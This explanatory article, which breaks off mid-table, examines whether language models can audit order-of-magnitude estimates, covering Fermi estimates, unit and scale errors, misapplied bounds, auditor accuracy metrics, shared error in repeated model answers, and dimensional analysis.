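# Can language models find misapplied bounds and mixed units in order-of-magnitude arguments?

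## What can be wrong with a rough estimate when the arithmetic is right?

An order-of-magnitude argument supports a conclusion that needs to be right only to within about a factor of ten. Scientists use such arguments to decide whether an experiment is worth running, and engineers use them to check whether a design is close to feasible. The most common form is the Fermi estimate, in which someone splits an unknown quantity into factors, guesses each one separately, and multiplies the guesses. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave of the first atomic bomb test passed him in 1945. He estimated from how far they moved that the bomb had released as much energy as 10 kilotons of TNT, while the true figure was about 20.

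*How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) collects about a thousand problems of this type to test AI systems. One asks how much water a school uses in a week. The paper's solution multiplies 7 days by 18 litres per student per day by 516 students and gets 65,016 litres. The five digits mean very little, since 18 litres is a guess and someone else might have guessed 10 or 40. The product only supports an estimate of some tens of thousands of litres.

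Because the answer is only good to a factor, it makes sense to measure errors as factors too. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, define the error in orders of magnitude (OOM) as

log₁₀(estimate) − log₁₀(true value).

Fermi's error was about −0.3 on this scale. An estimate ten times too high has an error of +1, and one ten times too low has an error of −1. With plain subtraction, if the true value is 1,000, the high estimate is off by 9,000 and the low one by only 900. Fortuna and Bertalanič count an answer as correct if it is within 0.5 OOM, roughly a factor of three either way, and as catastrophic if it is off by more than 2 OOM. In Symmetry's *The art of back-of-the-envelope calculations*, the physicist Stefan Funk, who taught a Stanford course on the subject, similarly calls being off by a factor of two or three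 "no big deal".

Logarithms also explain why multiplying several guesses works better than one might fear. They turn the product into a sum, and independent errors in a sum partly cancel. Suppose each of three factors is uncertain by about a factor of two, which is a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM. The standard deviations add in quadrature:

√(0.3² + 0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.52 OOM,

or a factor of 3.3. If all three guesses had been a factor of two too high, the product would have been eight times too high.

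The errors cancel only partially, though, so the product is still less certain than any one of its factors. Splitting a problem up therefore helps only when the parts are easier to guess than the whole. *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* gives the condition that the variances of the errors in the parts should sum to less than the variance of the error in a direct guess.

The errors also have to be independent to cancel, and often they aren't. Fortuna and Bertalanič had 15 language models answer 529 Fermi problems about 350 times each. Most of a model's error on a question was common to all its attempts, so averaging thirty attempts cut the error by a median of 1.7%. The experiment tested repeated guesses at one quantity, and errors in the factors of a single estimate may be more independent, but in both cases a shared error doesn't cancel.

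Cancellation also doesn't help when one factor is wildly wrong. In *Fermi Estimates*, Muehlhauser (2013) estimated how many new cars Americans buy in a year. He multiplied 15 sales per dealership per month by 12 months, 7.5 dealerships per town, 300 towns of at least 10,000 people per county, and 2,500 counties. The multiplication is correct and gives 1,012,500,000. He noticed at once that this was far too high for a country of 300 million people, and the figure he later looked up was about 5.5 million. Most of the error comes from the number of towns, since 300 per county would mean 750,000 towns with at least 7.5 billion inhabitants.

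### One estimate, four flaws

To see which check catches which mistake, suppose a hospital wants to know how long it would take to copy its archive of scans to a new data centre.

1. The hospital makes about 300 scans a day and has kept ten years of them, so the archive holds about 1 million scans.
2. A scan takes up about 1 gigabyte, which is 8 gigabits, so the archive comes to about 8 million gigabits.
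3. The hospital's network link carries 1 gigabit a second, so the copy takes about 8 million seconds.
4. A day has 86,400 seconds, so that is about 90 days.
5. The link cannot carry more than 1 gigabit a second, so no uncompressed copy sent over it can arrive in less than about 90 days.

Line 5 uses a bound, meaning a proved or physical limit that a quantity cannot exceed (an upper bound) or fall below (a lower bound), given stated conditions. Here the conditions are that the data travels over this link and that nobody compresses it first. (Estimators also use the word for something weaker. Muehlhauser, unsure how long teenagers watch television, sets "bounds" of 2 and 400 minutes a day and takes their geometric mean, about 28. Those are guesses, and nothing makes a value outside them impossible.)

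The estimate is fine as it stands. If line 4 instead read "about 9 days", it would contain an arithmetic error of −1 order of magnitude, and anyone who repeated the division would find it.

The example has a unit error instead if line 4 is restored and line 2 leaves out the conversion from bytes to bits. The archive is then 1 million gigabytes, line 3 divides that by 1 gigabit a second to get 1 million seconds, and line 4 converts this to 12 days. Redoing the arithmetic gives 12 days again. The reader can find the error only by carrying the units through the division: gigabytes divided by gigabits per second gives seconds with a stray factor of 8. The result is 0.9 OOM too low, but it doesn't look odd because 12 days is as believable as 90.

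A scale error is any result that is wrong by a large factor, whatever the cause, so a large enough unit error produces one too. Scale errors are harder to catch when the units are consistent. Suppose line 1 says that the hospital makes 110,000 scans a day, because somebody mistook a year's count for a day's. Scans per day times days still gives scans, every later line follows from the one before, and the copy takes about 37,000 days, or a century. Comparing the scan rate with a known quantity exposes the error. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the hospital would be finishing more than one scan a second. Using a count for the wrong population can cause the same kind of error, for instance if 110,000 were the daily count for all the country's hospitals combined.

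The last error is a misapplied bound. Line 5 now reads: "The link cannot carry more than 1 gigabit a second, so the archive cannot reach the new data centre in less than about 90 days." The limit applies to the link, but the archive doesn't have to use the link. Fifty 20-terabyte hard drives would hold all of it, and a van could deliver them within days. No number has changed, the arithmetic and units are right, and 90 days is plausible, so to catch the error the reader has to ask what the bound applies to and what it assumes.

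Someone could also misapply the same bound by using it in the wrong direction, promising the copy in *at most* 90 days even though other traffic on the link can only slow it down. Or they could use it as an estimate, mistaking the link's top speed for its speed on a working day. The error in the van version has no natural size in OOM, because 90 days is still a good estimate of the time over the network and only the word "cannot" is false.

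Recalculation catches the arithmetic slip but none of the other errors. Published classifications don't always separate these errors. *PhysElite* (2026), a set of olympiad-level physics problems for language models, classes both arithmetic errors and unit-conversion errors as "numerical mistake", and it groups the use of a law outside its valid conditions with the choice of the wrong principle. A count of numerical mistakes under that scheme doesn't show how many of them a calculator would have caught.

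### Solving, judging and auditing

Solving a problem means producing an estimate. Judging an answer means deciding whether the final number is acceptable, often by comparing it with a reference. Auditing an argument means reading it in finished form to decide whether it is sound and, if it isn't, where it first fails. Someone good at solving and judging could still miss the hospital's misapplied bound, because they would have reached 90 days themselves.

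In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) labelled 237 physics solutions written by three language models. They found 24 that reached the correct answer despite a false step, so a judge who checks only the answers would pass all 24.

The first error is defined as the earliest numbered step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. Trying an approach and dropping it doesn't count as an error if everything said along the way was true. For rough estimates, this definition has to allow for approximation. "A scan takes up about 1 gigabyte" is probably false of nearly every scan, but it isn't an error.

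Several numbers describe how well an auditor does, and they are easiest to understand with real counts. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical-physics calculations, gave models 150 worksheets with an error planted on purpose and 150 correct ones. The counts for three of the models are below.

| Model | Flawed, flagged | Flawed, error located | Sound, flagged | Sound, not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
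| GPT-6.1 Sol | 148 | 148 | 0 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 135 | 133 | 5 | 145 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 142 | 109 | 63 | 87 |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of flawed arguments that the auditor flags. Specificity is the share of sound arguments that it leaves unflagged. DeepSeek V4 Pro has higher recall than GPT-6 Luna (95% against 90%) but much lower specificity (58% against 97%). Balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and specificity, is 76% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 93% for Luna. An auditor that flagged every argument would have perfect recall but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing.

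Precision is the share of flags that point to a real flaw. It is 69% for DeepSeek V4 Pro (142 of 205) and 96% for Luna (135 of 140), but these figures depend on half the worksheets being flawed. If only 50 arguments in 1,000 were flawed, and the models flagged flawed and sound ones at the same rates as before, Luna would flag 45 flawed arguments and about 32 sound ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro would flag 47 flawed arguments and about 400 sound ones, so only about one in ten of its flags would point to a real flaw. Specificity therefore matters a lot when auditing ordinary work, where most arguments are presumably sound.

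Localisation means naming the step at which the argument first goes wrong. Luna does this on 89% of the flawed worksheets and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 73%, counting misses as failures. In 33 cases, DeepSeek's model flagged a flawed worksheet without finding the flaw. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) complain in *FindTheFlaws* that researchers on AI oversight have mostly studied whether judges reach the right verdict, and far less whether they identify the true problem when they reject something. A judge that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason may not get the next argument right.

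A model's ability to locate errors is also hard to score. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of human annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Some of a model's apparent mistakes in locating errors could therefore reflect disagreement about the answer key.

### Why rough estimates are hard to oversee

Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI work they couldn't check unaided or lack the resources to check. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, stress the first difficulty, that the systems may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs and that the supervisors have no straightforward way to be certain their decisions are right. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits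 to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the second to become a problem sooner. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes three quarters or more of their new code, and the volume threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too hard for experts to follow. An audit by a language model might help with both problems, since a person who can't read every step may still be able to check the one the model flags.

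A rough estimate usually can't be checked against a reference answer, because people estimate when they don't have the true figure. Two sound estimates of the same quantity can also use different factors and differ fivefold, so a disagreement between them is weak evidence that either is wrong.

Both facts cause trouble for models that mark answers. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models from late 2025 mark 1,151 answers to school and university physics questions. They looked at the rare cases where all five contradicted the human mark. Without the official solution, the models gave full marks to 13 answers that deserved none, often because they missed an order-of-magnitude error, a missing unit conversion or a misapplied assumption. They also gave zero to 9 answers that deserved full marks,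 including reasonable Fermi estimates of quantities such as the number of books a library could shelve.

Supplying the official solutions cut the wrongly accepted answers from 13 to 2 but raised the wrongly rejected ones from 9 to 12. These are a few hand-picked cases, so they are better evidence of how marking fails than of how often. Still, a reference solution seems to help most when a problem has one exact answer, which Fermi problems lack.

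## Can a model audit an estimate by redoing it?

When an auditor has no reference answer, the simplest way to check a rough estimate is to estimate the same quantity again, without looking at the original, and flag the original if the two numbers are far apart. How well this works depends mostly on the auditor's accuracy.

Suppose that the error of a sound estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM and that the error of the auditor's own estimate has one of 0.5 OOM. (Both figures are illustrative.) If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of

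√(0.3² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.58 OOM.

Suppose the auditor flags any original that differs from the re-estimate by more than one OOM. For a sound original, that threshold is 1.7 standard deviations from the expected gap of zero, so the auditor wrongly flags about 9% of sound originals. If the original contains a tenfold error, the gaps centre on one OOM instead, so the auditor catches the error about half the time. It would catch a hundredfold error 96% of the time.

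If 50 estimates in 1,000 contained a tenfold error, this auditor would flag about 25 of them, along with about 82 sound ones, so fewer than one flag in four would be correct. Lowering the threshold to half an OOM would catch more errors but also flag many more sound estimates. The table gives the same calculation for three auditors, still assuming an error of 0.3 OOM in a sound original.

| Auditor's error | Tenfold errors caught, threshold 1 OOM | Sound estimates flagged, threshold 1 OOM | Tenfold errors caught, threshold 0.5 OOM | Sound estimates flagged, threshold 0.5 OOM |
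| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 0.1% | 95% | 10% |
| 0.5 OOM | 50% | 9% | 81% | 39% |
| 1.2 OOM | 55% | 42% | 77% | 69% |

At a false-alarm rate of about 10%, a perfect auditor catches 95% of tenfold errors and the 0.5 OOM auditor catches half. The auditor in the last row does barely better than chance at either threshold.

### How accurate are the re-estimates?

Early language models were bad at making estimates. In 2021, Kalyan and colleagues fine-tuned T5, then a leading language model, on Fermi problems. An answer scored 1 if it matched the reference exactly and lost a third of a point for each order of magnitude of error, down to a minimum of 0. T5 averaged 0.21, slightly less than the 0.22 earned by answering "1,000" to every question.

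One of T5's few successes shows that an audit that compares only totals can miss bad reasoning. Asked how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment, the model produced a program that multiplied 10,000 airborne people by 10 "stations in Europe". The result, 100,000, is close to the reference answer of 85,090, though the reasoning is nonsense.

Models have improved a lot since then. Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026), a results page for a Fermi benchmark in development, reports that an unnamed frontier model averaged 0.606 on the same 557 test questions in May 2026, with a median of 0.737. Half the answers were therefore more than 0.79 OOM from the reference, or a factor of about six. If the errors were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 1.2 OOM, as in the last row of the table.

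The model is probably better than that, because some of the disagreement comes from the references. Many of them are rough estimates too, and Sentinel warns that some are plainly wrong, including one that uses the wrong formula for a physics question. The model did best on quantities between 1 and 1,000 (0.67) and worst on quantities below 1 (0.39). The number of steps in the reference solution made almost no difference.

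A re-estimate can also contain the kind of mistake the audit is meant to find. In another test on a page by Sentinel (2026), a model estimated what fraction of the Grand Canyon the world's annual production of concrete would fill. It estimated the canyon's volume well, but it put concrete production at 4 to 5 billion tonnes a year. That is roughly the figure for cement, which makes up only about a seventh of concrete by weight. The model's answer was about six times too low. If it had been auditing a sound estimate, its own error would have caused the entire gap of nearly 0.8 OOM.

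A fixed threshold is also the same for easy and hard questions. The auditor might do better if it gave a range for each estimate and flagged only originals outside it, but models give ranges that are much too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, built a test called FermiEval from Science Olympiad questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. They asked small commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, for ranges that should contain the answer 99% of the time. On average the ranges contained it 65% of the time, so an auditor relying on them would flag about a third of exactly correct originals.

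Requesting a higher confidence level barely improved coverage. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time when it was prompted for 90% confidence, and 64% when it was prompted for 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if each query gave it only a random slice of the distribution it could infer, which leaves out the tails. Coverage would then level off at about the size of the slice, whatever confidence level was requested. This explanation fits the small difference between the two figures, but it is still a hypothesis.

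Conformal prediction is a statistical way to repair the model's intervals. The tester takes questions with known answers, measures how far the answers fall outside the model's intervals, and widens later intervals by a margin that would have covered 99% of those answers. In FermiEval this brought coverage close to 99%. The guarantee holds on average over questions like the ones used for calibration, so it offers little assurance about an unusual estimate. Wider intervals also make the audit miss more flawed estimates.

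Newer models are still overconfident. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for population statistics such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. The best models' point estimates were good; Opus 4.5's median error was about 23%, or roughly 0.1 OOM. These aren't Fermi problems, though. Many of the answers are percentages, which leave less room for enormous errors, and each question asks for one quantity instead of a product of several. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) reports less impressive results from a similar test of six frontier models, whose estimates were about as good as those based on five samples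 from the underlying data.

More reasoning gave no consistent gain in accuracy or coverage. Hobor and colleagues also tested web search in a small preliminary experiment. It increased the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%, though it may have helped GPT-5.2, the weakest of the models they compared. Web search therefore does not necessarily make an auditor more accurate.

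### Why asking again helps so little

The obvious remedy for a noisy auditor is to ask it many times and average. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. To explain why thirty attempts were hardly better than one, they split the error of each answer into three parts:

error = μ + c + u.

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is its average error on this question minus μ, and u is the error of this answer minus the model's average error on the question. Suppose a model's answers are on average 0.2 OOM too high over all questions but 1.3 OOM too high on one question. Then μ is 0.2 and c is 1.1, and an answer to that question that is 1.6 OOM too high has a u of 0.3.

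Averaging repeated answers shrinks only u. How much that helps depends on the share of the variance that comes from c:

ρ = A / (A + B),

where A is the variance of c across questions and B is the average variance of u within a question. For the median model ρ was 0.906. The number of independent answers that N answers are worth is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which for N = 30 gives 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) ≈ 1.10. If the 0.5 OOM auditor's errors had this structure, averaging thirty re-estimates would lower its false alarms from about 9% to 8%. With thirty independent errors, the rate would fall to 0.1%.

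The copies of a model don't influence one another here, and their errors on any one question are practically uncorrelated, but their answers scatter around the same wrong value. Using different models helps somewhat. Single answers from two different models correlate at 0.591, and thirty answers with that correlation are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

Shared error is a bigger problem when a model also wrote the original estimate. If the same model writes the estimate and audits it, μ and c cancel when the auditor subtracts one answer from the other. The two numbers can then agree closely while both are off by a factor of a hundred. Re-estimation can still catch a slip made only once, such as a lost factor of a thousand in the original, but it misses a false belief that both attempts rely on.

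Part of the shared error is compression, as all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. The median crossover was at 10^6.3, or about 2 million, and the slopes ran from −0.21 to −0.48. At a slope of −0.3, a model would put a quantity of 2 billion at about 250 million. But compression explains only a median 17% of the variance of c. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a linear correction to questions with known answers. It removed the overall bias μ but left A practically unchanged, because a correction based only on the size of an estimate can't identify which questions the model has misjudged. Faulty reference answers seem to be a minor cause, since removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect references changed the models' common error by only about 5%.

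Agreement after a debate is poor evidence that an estimate is right, because debate made the models agree without making them much more accurate. In teams of five copies, each copy saw its teammates' answers and revised its own twice. The spread within a team fell by 93%, from 0.211 to 0.014 OOM, but the standard deviation of c stayed at 2.64 OOM. Even counting the gain from averaging, debate reduced the total error by only 2.1%, and it used fifteen times as much computation as a single answer. Copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much. Because of a software fault, some teams saw misread numbers, but leaving those teams out didn't change the result.

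Other changes to the set-up did little or backfired:

- Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies, but no mixture was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.
- Giving each model in a team a different template for splitting up the problem reduced the error by 4.6%, which was no longer significant after correction for the number of prompts tested.
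- Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the answers more varied, changed the error by about 1% at most.
- Having a program multiply the factors that the models listed increased the error by 0.54 OOM. The share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič attribute the last result to the choice of factors. Exact multiplication doesn't correct bad factors, and the product of several can be further off than a direct guess. The result is surprising if one expects a model's errors in a Fermi estimate to come from arithmetic.

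Averaging looked more promising in *Probing LLM World Models*, where Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) found that taking the median of many sampled answers consistently improved guesses at quantities such as the number of marbles in a cup. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested their models on 15 questions of this type and saw a median gain of 2.1%, though one model gained 21.7%. The two findings are compatible, because averaging helps when a model's answers to one question vary a lot and their centre is roughly right.

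It is unclear how far these results apply to the best current models. The 15 models have between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and 11 have fewer than 15 billion. They ran with their thinking modes off and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. On the main benchmark they were within 0.5 OOM only 12–34% of the time, depending on the model. Frontier models presumably have a much smaller c, but nobody seems to have measured c's share of their error on Fermi problems. If that share is still near 0.9, methods that run several auditors in parallel would gain far more from a better auditor than from many copies of the same one.

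### Exact physics problems are different

Frontier models look much stronger when a problem has one right answer. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review the 152 questions on which graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model. The questions came from three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams. The physicists blamed the benchmark or the grader in 148 cases and the model in four.

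In 91 of the 148 cases, the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer, usually because it failed to match an equivalent expression. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as (√6/18)P, which is equal. Only the other 57 cases are relevant to auditing, because in those the question or the reference solution was wrong.

The pattern was similar on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard questions written by experts. Of 98 cases, the reviewers traced 86 to faulty questions or references, 4 to graders and 8 to the model. Across all four benchmarks, 143 of the 155 cases that were not grading mistakes came from faults in the human-written material.

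The model may not have been right all 143 times, because the reviewers counted ambiguous questions and missing assumptions as benchmark errors, and such a question may have no single right answer. One question in CritPt, another expert-written benchmark, could be read using either of two conventions for quantum spins, and the choice changes the energy by a factor of four. An order-of-magnitude argument might also leave a convention unstated, and a reader who assumed the other one would think it had a scale error.

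Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, give a clearer example of a model correcting experts. They collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to web search and programming tools, got 49 right in a single run, at an average cost below $3 per problem. It seemed at first to have gotten several more wrong, but when the experts rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was correct in each case.

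Astra helped find these errors, but it wasn't auditing in the sense used here because it never read the experts' solutions. People noticed the errors when they followed up on disagreements between Astra and the experts, and the experts decided who was right.

### When does a disagreement count against the original?

A disagreement is strong evidence against the original if the solver is rarely wrong on problems of that kind. Suppose, again for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 reference solutions are wrong and that the solver never makes the same mistake as the reference. A solver that is wrong 2% of the time would disagree with the 100 bad references and 18 good ones, so about 85% of the disagreements would involve a bad reference. A solver that is wrong 30% of the time would disagree with the same 100 bad references and 270 good ones, which lowers the share to 27%.

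The share was about that low in one real check. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* compared models' answers with the official answers to cybersecurity benchmarks and flagged 1,140 questions. Of the 998 that a source-based verifier then examined, 23.8% had a wrong official answer and 65.4% had a correct one. The filter was lenient, and the models agreed unanimously on only 84 of the 1,140 questions. The physicists, by contrast, reviewed only questions on which every attempt had failed.

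Redoing an estimate is a weaker check than it seems, because models often make the same mistake. On a multiple-choice test with images, *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, against 26–27% by chance. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) makes a similar point about seven runs that all reject the official answer. Of three suspicious questions checked by hand in that work, only one had independent support for the official answer being wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that comparing two models' answers also stops working when the models have the same gaps in their knowledge.

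Models also share mistakes in physics. On a problem set in four-dimensional spacetime, two of the weaker models that Chandra and colleagues tested used formulas from a paper about five dimensions. Even strong models can repeat an error. Ansari and colleagues describe a question about a projectile that explodes in flight, where all four of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts applied a centre-of-mass argument to the places where the fragments land. The argument needs the positions of all the fragments at one instant, but they can land at different times, so the four identical answers showed only that the model was consistent.

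Agreement between models is stronger evidence when the answer is hard to reach by accident. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that several models had been giving the same answer, 281718171540, to a mathematics problem whose statement contained an error. That answer was correct for the problem as stated. On a multiple-choice question, models might all choose option C for different bad reasons, but they are unlikely to arrive at the same twelve digits unless they did the same calculation. They could still all have made the same false assumption, so someone has to compare the derivations.

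Most of these advantages disappear for a Fermi estimate. Two sound answers can differ fivefold, the solver's own error is large, and two estimates can easily agree to within a factor of ten by luck. But an auditor can still accept the original's inputs and redo only the calculation, which has an exact answer. In the hospital example, the stated inputs give about 93 days. If the original reports 12 because of the unit error, the factor of eight is clearly a mistake, since both calculations use the same inputs. If the 0.5 OOM auditor instead estimated every input afresh and used a threshold of one OOM, it would catch that error only 43% of the time.

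The drawback of fixing the inputs is that the auditor no longer checks them. It would accept the figure of 110,000 scans a day and correctly calculate from it that the copy takes a century.

### Why the total doesn't show which step failed

Even when a re-estimate correctly flags an error, it may not show which factor is wrong. When an estimate multiplies several factors, the error of the total in OOM is the sum of the factors' errors. Suppose a re-estimate of the hospital's copying time is eight times higher than the original. The original may have failed to convert bytes to bits, undercounted the scans by a factor of eight, or overstated the link's speed by the same factor. The auditor may also have made the opposite mistake. Each of these mistakes would produce the same gap of 0.9 OOM.

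Comparing the two estimates factor by factor helps locate an error only if they use the same factors. An auditor who starts from the hospital's total spending on storage, for example, has no scan count to compare. Splitting the problem differently makes the second estimate more independent, which helps in detecting an error, but it also makes the error harder to locate.

Errors can also cancel. If the original has ten times too many scans and a link that is ten times too fast, its total is right, and even a perfect re-estimate will agree with it. T5's imaginary stations led to a good answer about air passengers in the same way.

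Re-estimation can't catch the hospital's misapplied bound at all, because that flaw leaves the number unchanged.

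## Can models notice mixed units and wrong scales?

A thousandfold error reached print in *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book by the journalist Karen Hao, though almost any re-estimate would expose an error that large. Google had proposed a data centre in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people in Santiago, Chile. According to the book's original text, the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as all the residents together.

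Hao (2025) later published a correction with the full calculation. Google had told the Chilean government that the data centre could use 169 litres of drinking water a second, or 5,329,584,000 litres a year. A government document listed the residents' use in 2019 as 5,097,946 litres, and dividing the first annual figure by the second gives 1,045. The division is correct, but the document's figures were in cubic metres, despite the label "litros de agua". A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the residents had used 5,097,946,720 litres and the ratio should have been 1.045.

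The error came to light after Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, divided the municipality's supposed water use by its population:

5,097,946 litres ÷ 365 days ÷ 88,000 people ≈ 0.16 litres per person per day.

An adult has to drink at least ten times as much to stay alive, and the average Chilean buys about 180 litres a day from the municipal supply. With the unit corrected, the same division gives 159 litres. Masley guessed that the error came from a local document that gave a larger area's water use in cubic metres, because Hao's number of litres looked like one of its figures.

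In his own post, he mistakenly converts 3.8 million litres a day into 1,767,000,000 litres a year, but 3.8 million times 365 is 1,387,000,000. The difference is only 0.1 orders of magnitude and doesn't affect his conclusion, so an auditor of rough estimates should probably ignore it.

Masley also objects that 169 litres a second is the most the data centre would have been allowed to draw. Another Google data centre with the same limit used about a fifth of it. Hao kept the figure because there is no agreed amount to reduce it by and companies can ask for a higher limit later. The corrected sentence says the data centre "could use" more water than the residents. That fairly describes a limit, though some readers may take it for a forecast.

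### What a dimensional check can catch

The standard defence against unit errors is dimensional analysis, which tests whether the quantities in a calculation fit together. It takes three steps.

1. Write each quantity as a product of powers of base dimensions such as mass (M), length (L) and time (T). A volume is L³, a speed is L T⁻¹ and a density is M L⁻³.
2. Add the exponents when the calculation multiplies two quantities, and subtract them when it divides.
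3. Confirm that both sides of every equation have the same exponents, and that the calculation never adds or compares quantities whose exponents differ.

The Reynolds number, which engineers use to predict whether the flow in a pipe will be turbulent, is a good example. It is ρUD/μ, where ρ is the fluid's density, U its speed, D the pipe's diameter and μ the fluid's viscosity, which has dimensions M L⁻¹ T⁻¹. The check gives

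(M L⁻³)(L T⁻¹)(L) / (M L⁻¹ T⁻¹) = 1,

so the Reynolds number is a pure number, as it should be. If someone left out the diameter, the result would have the dimension L⁻¹ and the mistake would show.

A units check would not catch a stray factor of 2, because the factor has no dimension, or a lost zero like the one in a widely reported calculation about black plastic kitchenware. *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a set of 520 questions in condensed matter physics and related theory, includes an example of this kind of error. The problem was to find the lifetime of a particle that decays into two lighter ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro derived the right formula, with a factor of 8π, and then confirmed that the units were right. OpenAI's o3 derived the same formula but with 32π, which makes the lifetime four times too long, and Gemini's check would have passed that answer too.

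A dimensional check also misses mismatched units of the same dimension. Litres and cubic metres both have the dimension of length cubed, so the ratio of two volumes is dimensionless whether or not their units match. As with the hospital's bytes and bits, carrying the units through the calculation exposes the mismatch. Dividing litres by cubic metres leaves "litres per cubic metre" uncancelled, which shows that a factor of 1,000 is missing.

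Carrying the units doesn't help if the label in the source is wrong. Hao's calculation also passes this stricter check, because it divides litres a year by litres a year and the units cancel. To find the error, a reader needs knowledge from outside the calculation, such as how much water a person uses.

The last blind spot is a comparison between quantities that share a name or a form but measure different things. Suppose a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and each passes on one signal a second, which makes 10¹⁴ "synaptic operations" a second. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second (FLOP/s, the usual measure of a computer's speed) then seems ten times as fast as the brain. Both figures have the dimension T⁻¹, and both count operations per second. But a synaptic operation is not a floating-point operation, and the comparison needs a conversion factor, namely how many floating-point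 operations it takes to reproduce what a synapse does with one signal. If it takes one, the chip is ten times faster. If it takes a hundred, the brain is ten times faster. No table of units contains this factor, because it depends on how much of a synapse's behaviour matters. (The figures here are only illustrative.)

Hao's second correction concerns a real error of this type. The book had said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. In the original study, that figure is for water *withdrawal*, which includes water that power stations take from a river and then return. Masley points out that the study's next sentence estimates consumption, meaning water that evaporates, at 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, against 4.2 to 6.6 billion for withdrawal. The book's figure was about eleven times too high for consumption, although the unit was right.

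Designers of unit-checking software sometimes have to add such distinctions by hand. The gray and the sievert, two units of radiation dose, are both one joule per kilogram, but the sievert also accounts for how harmful the radiation is. *MedPhysBench* uses a grading program that converts between units automatically, but it explicitly defines grays and sieverts as different quantities.

### Do models keep track of units?

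*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a school maths problem and had them complete it. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rewritten the steps in other units. In one problem, for example, Larry jogs for 30 minutes on each of eight days over two weeks, and the model must find the total in hours. The original solution converts 8 × 30 = 240 minutes to 4 hours. The altered version has 14,400 seconds in place of 240 minutes. In another condition, the steps contained a false equation, such as 9 × 4 = 15.

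The table gives each model's accuracy on 100 problems with the original steps and with converted units. The last column shows the change in accuracy when the steps contained a false equation instead.

| Model | Original steps | Converted units | Change (points) | Change with a false equation (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 96% | −1 | −8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 98% | −2 | +1 |
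| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 95% | −3 | −4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 96% | −3 | +1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97% | 92% | −5 | −5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96% | 90% | −6 | −6 |
| Ministral 8B | 95% | 89% | −6 | −29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 80% | −7 | −35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 100% | 93% | −7 | −3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 91% | −8 | −7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 85% | 74% | −11 | −56 |
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 77% | −20 | −25 |
| Ministral 3B | 83% | 50% | −33 | −58 |

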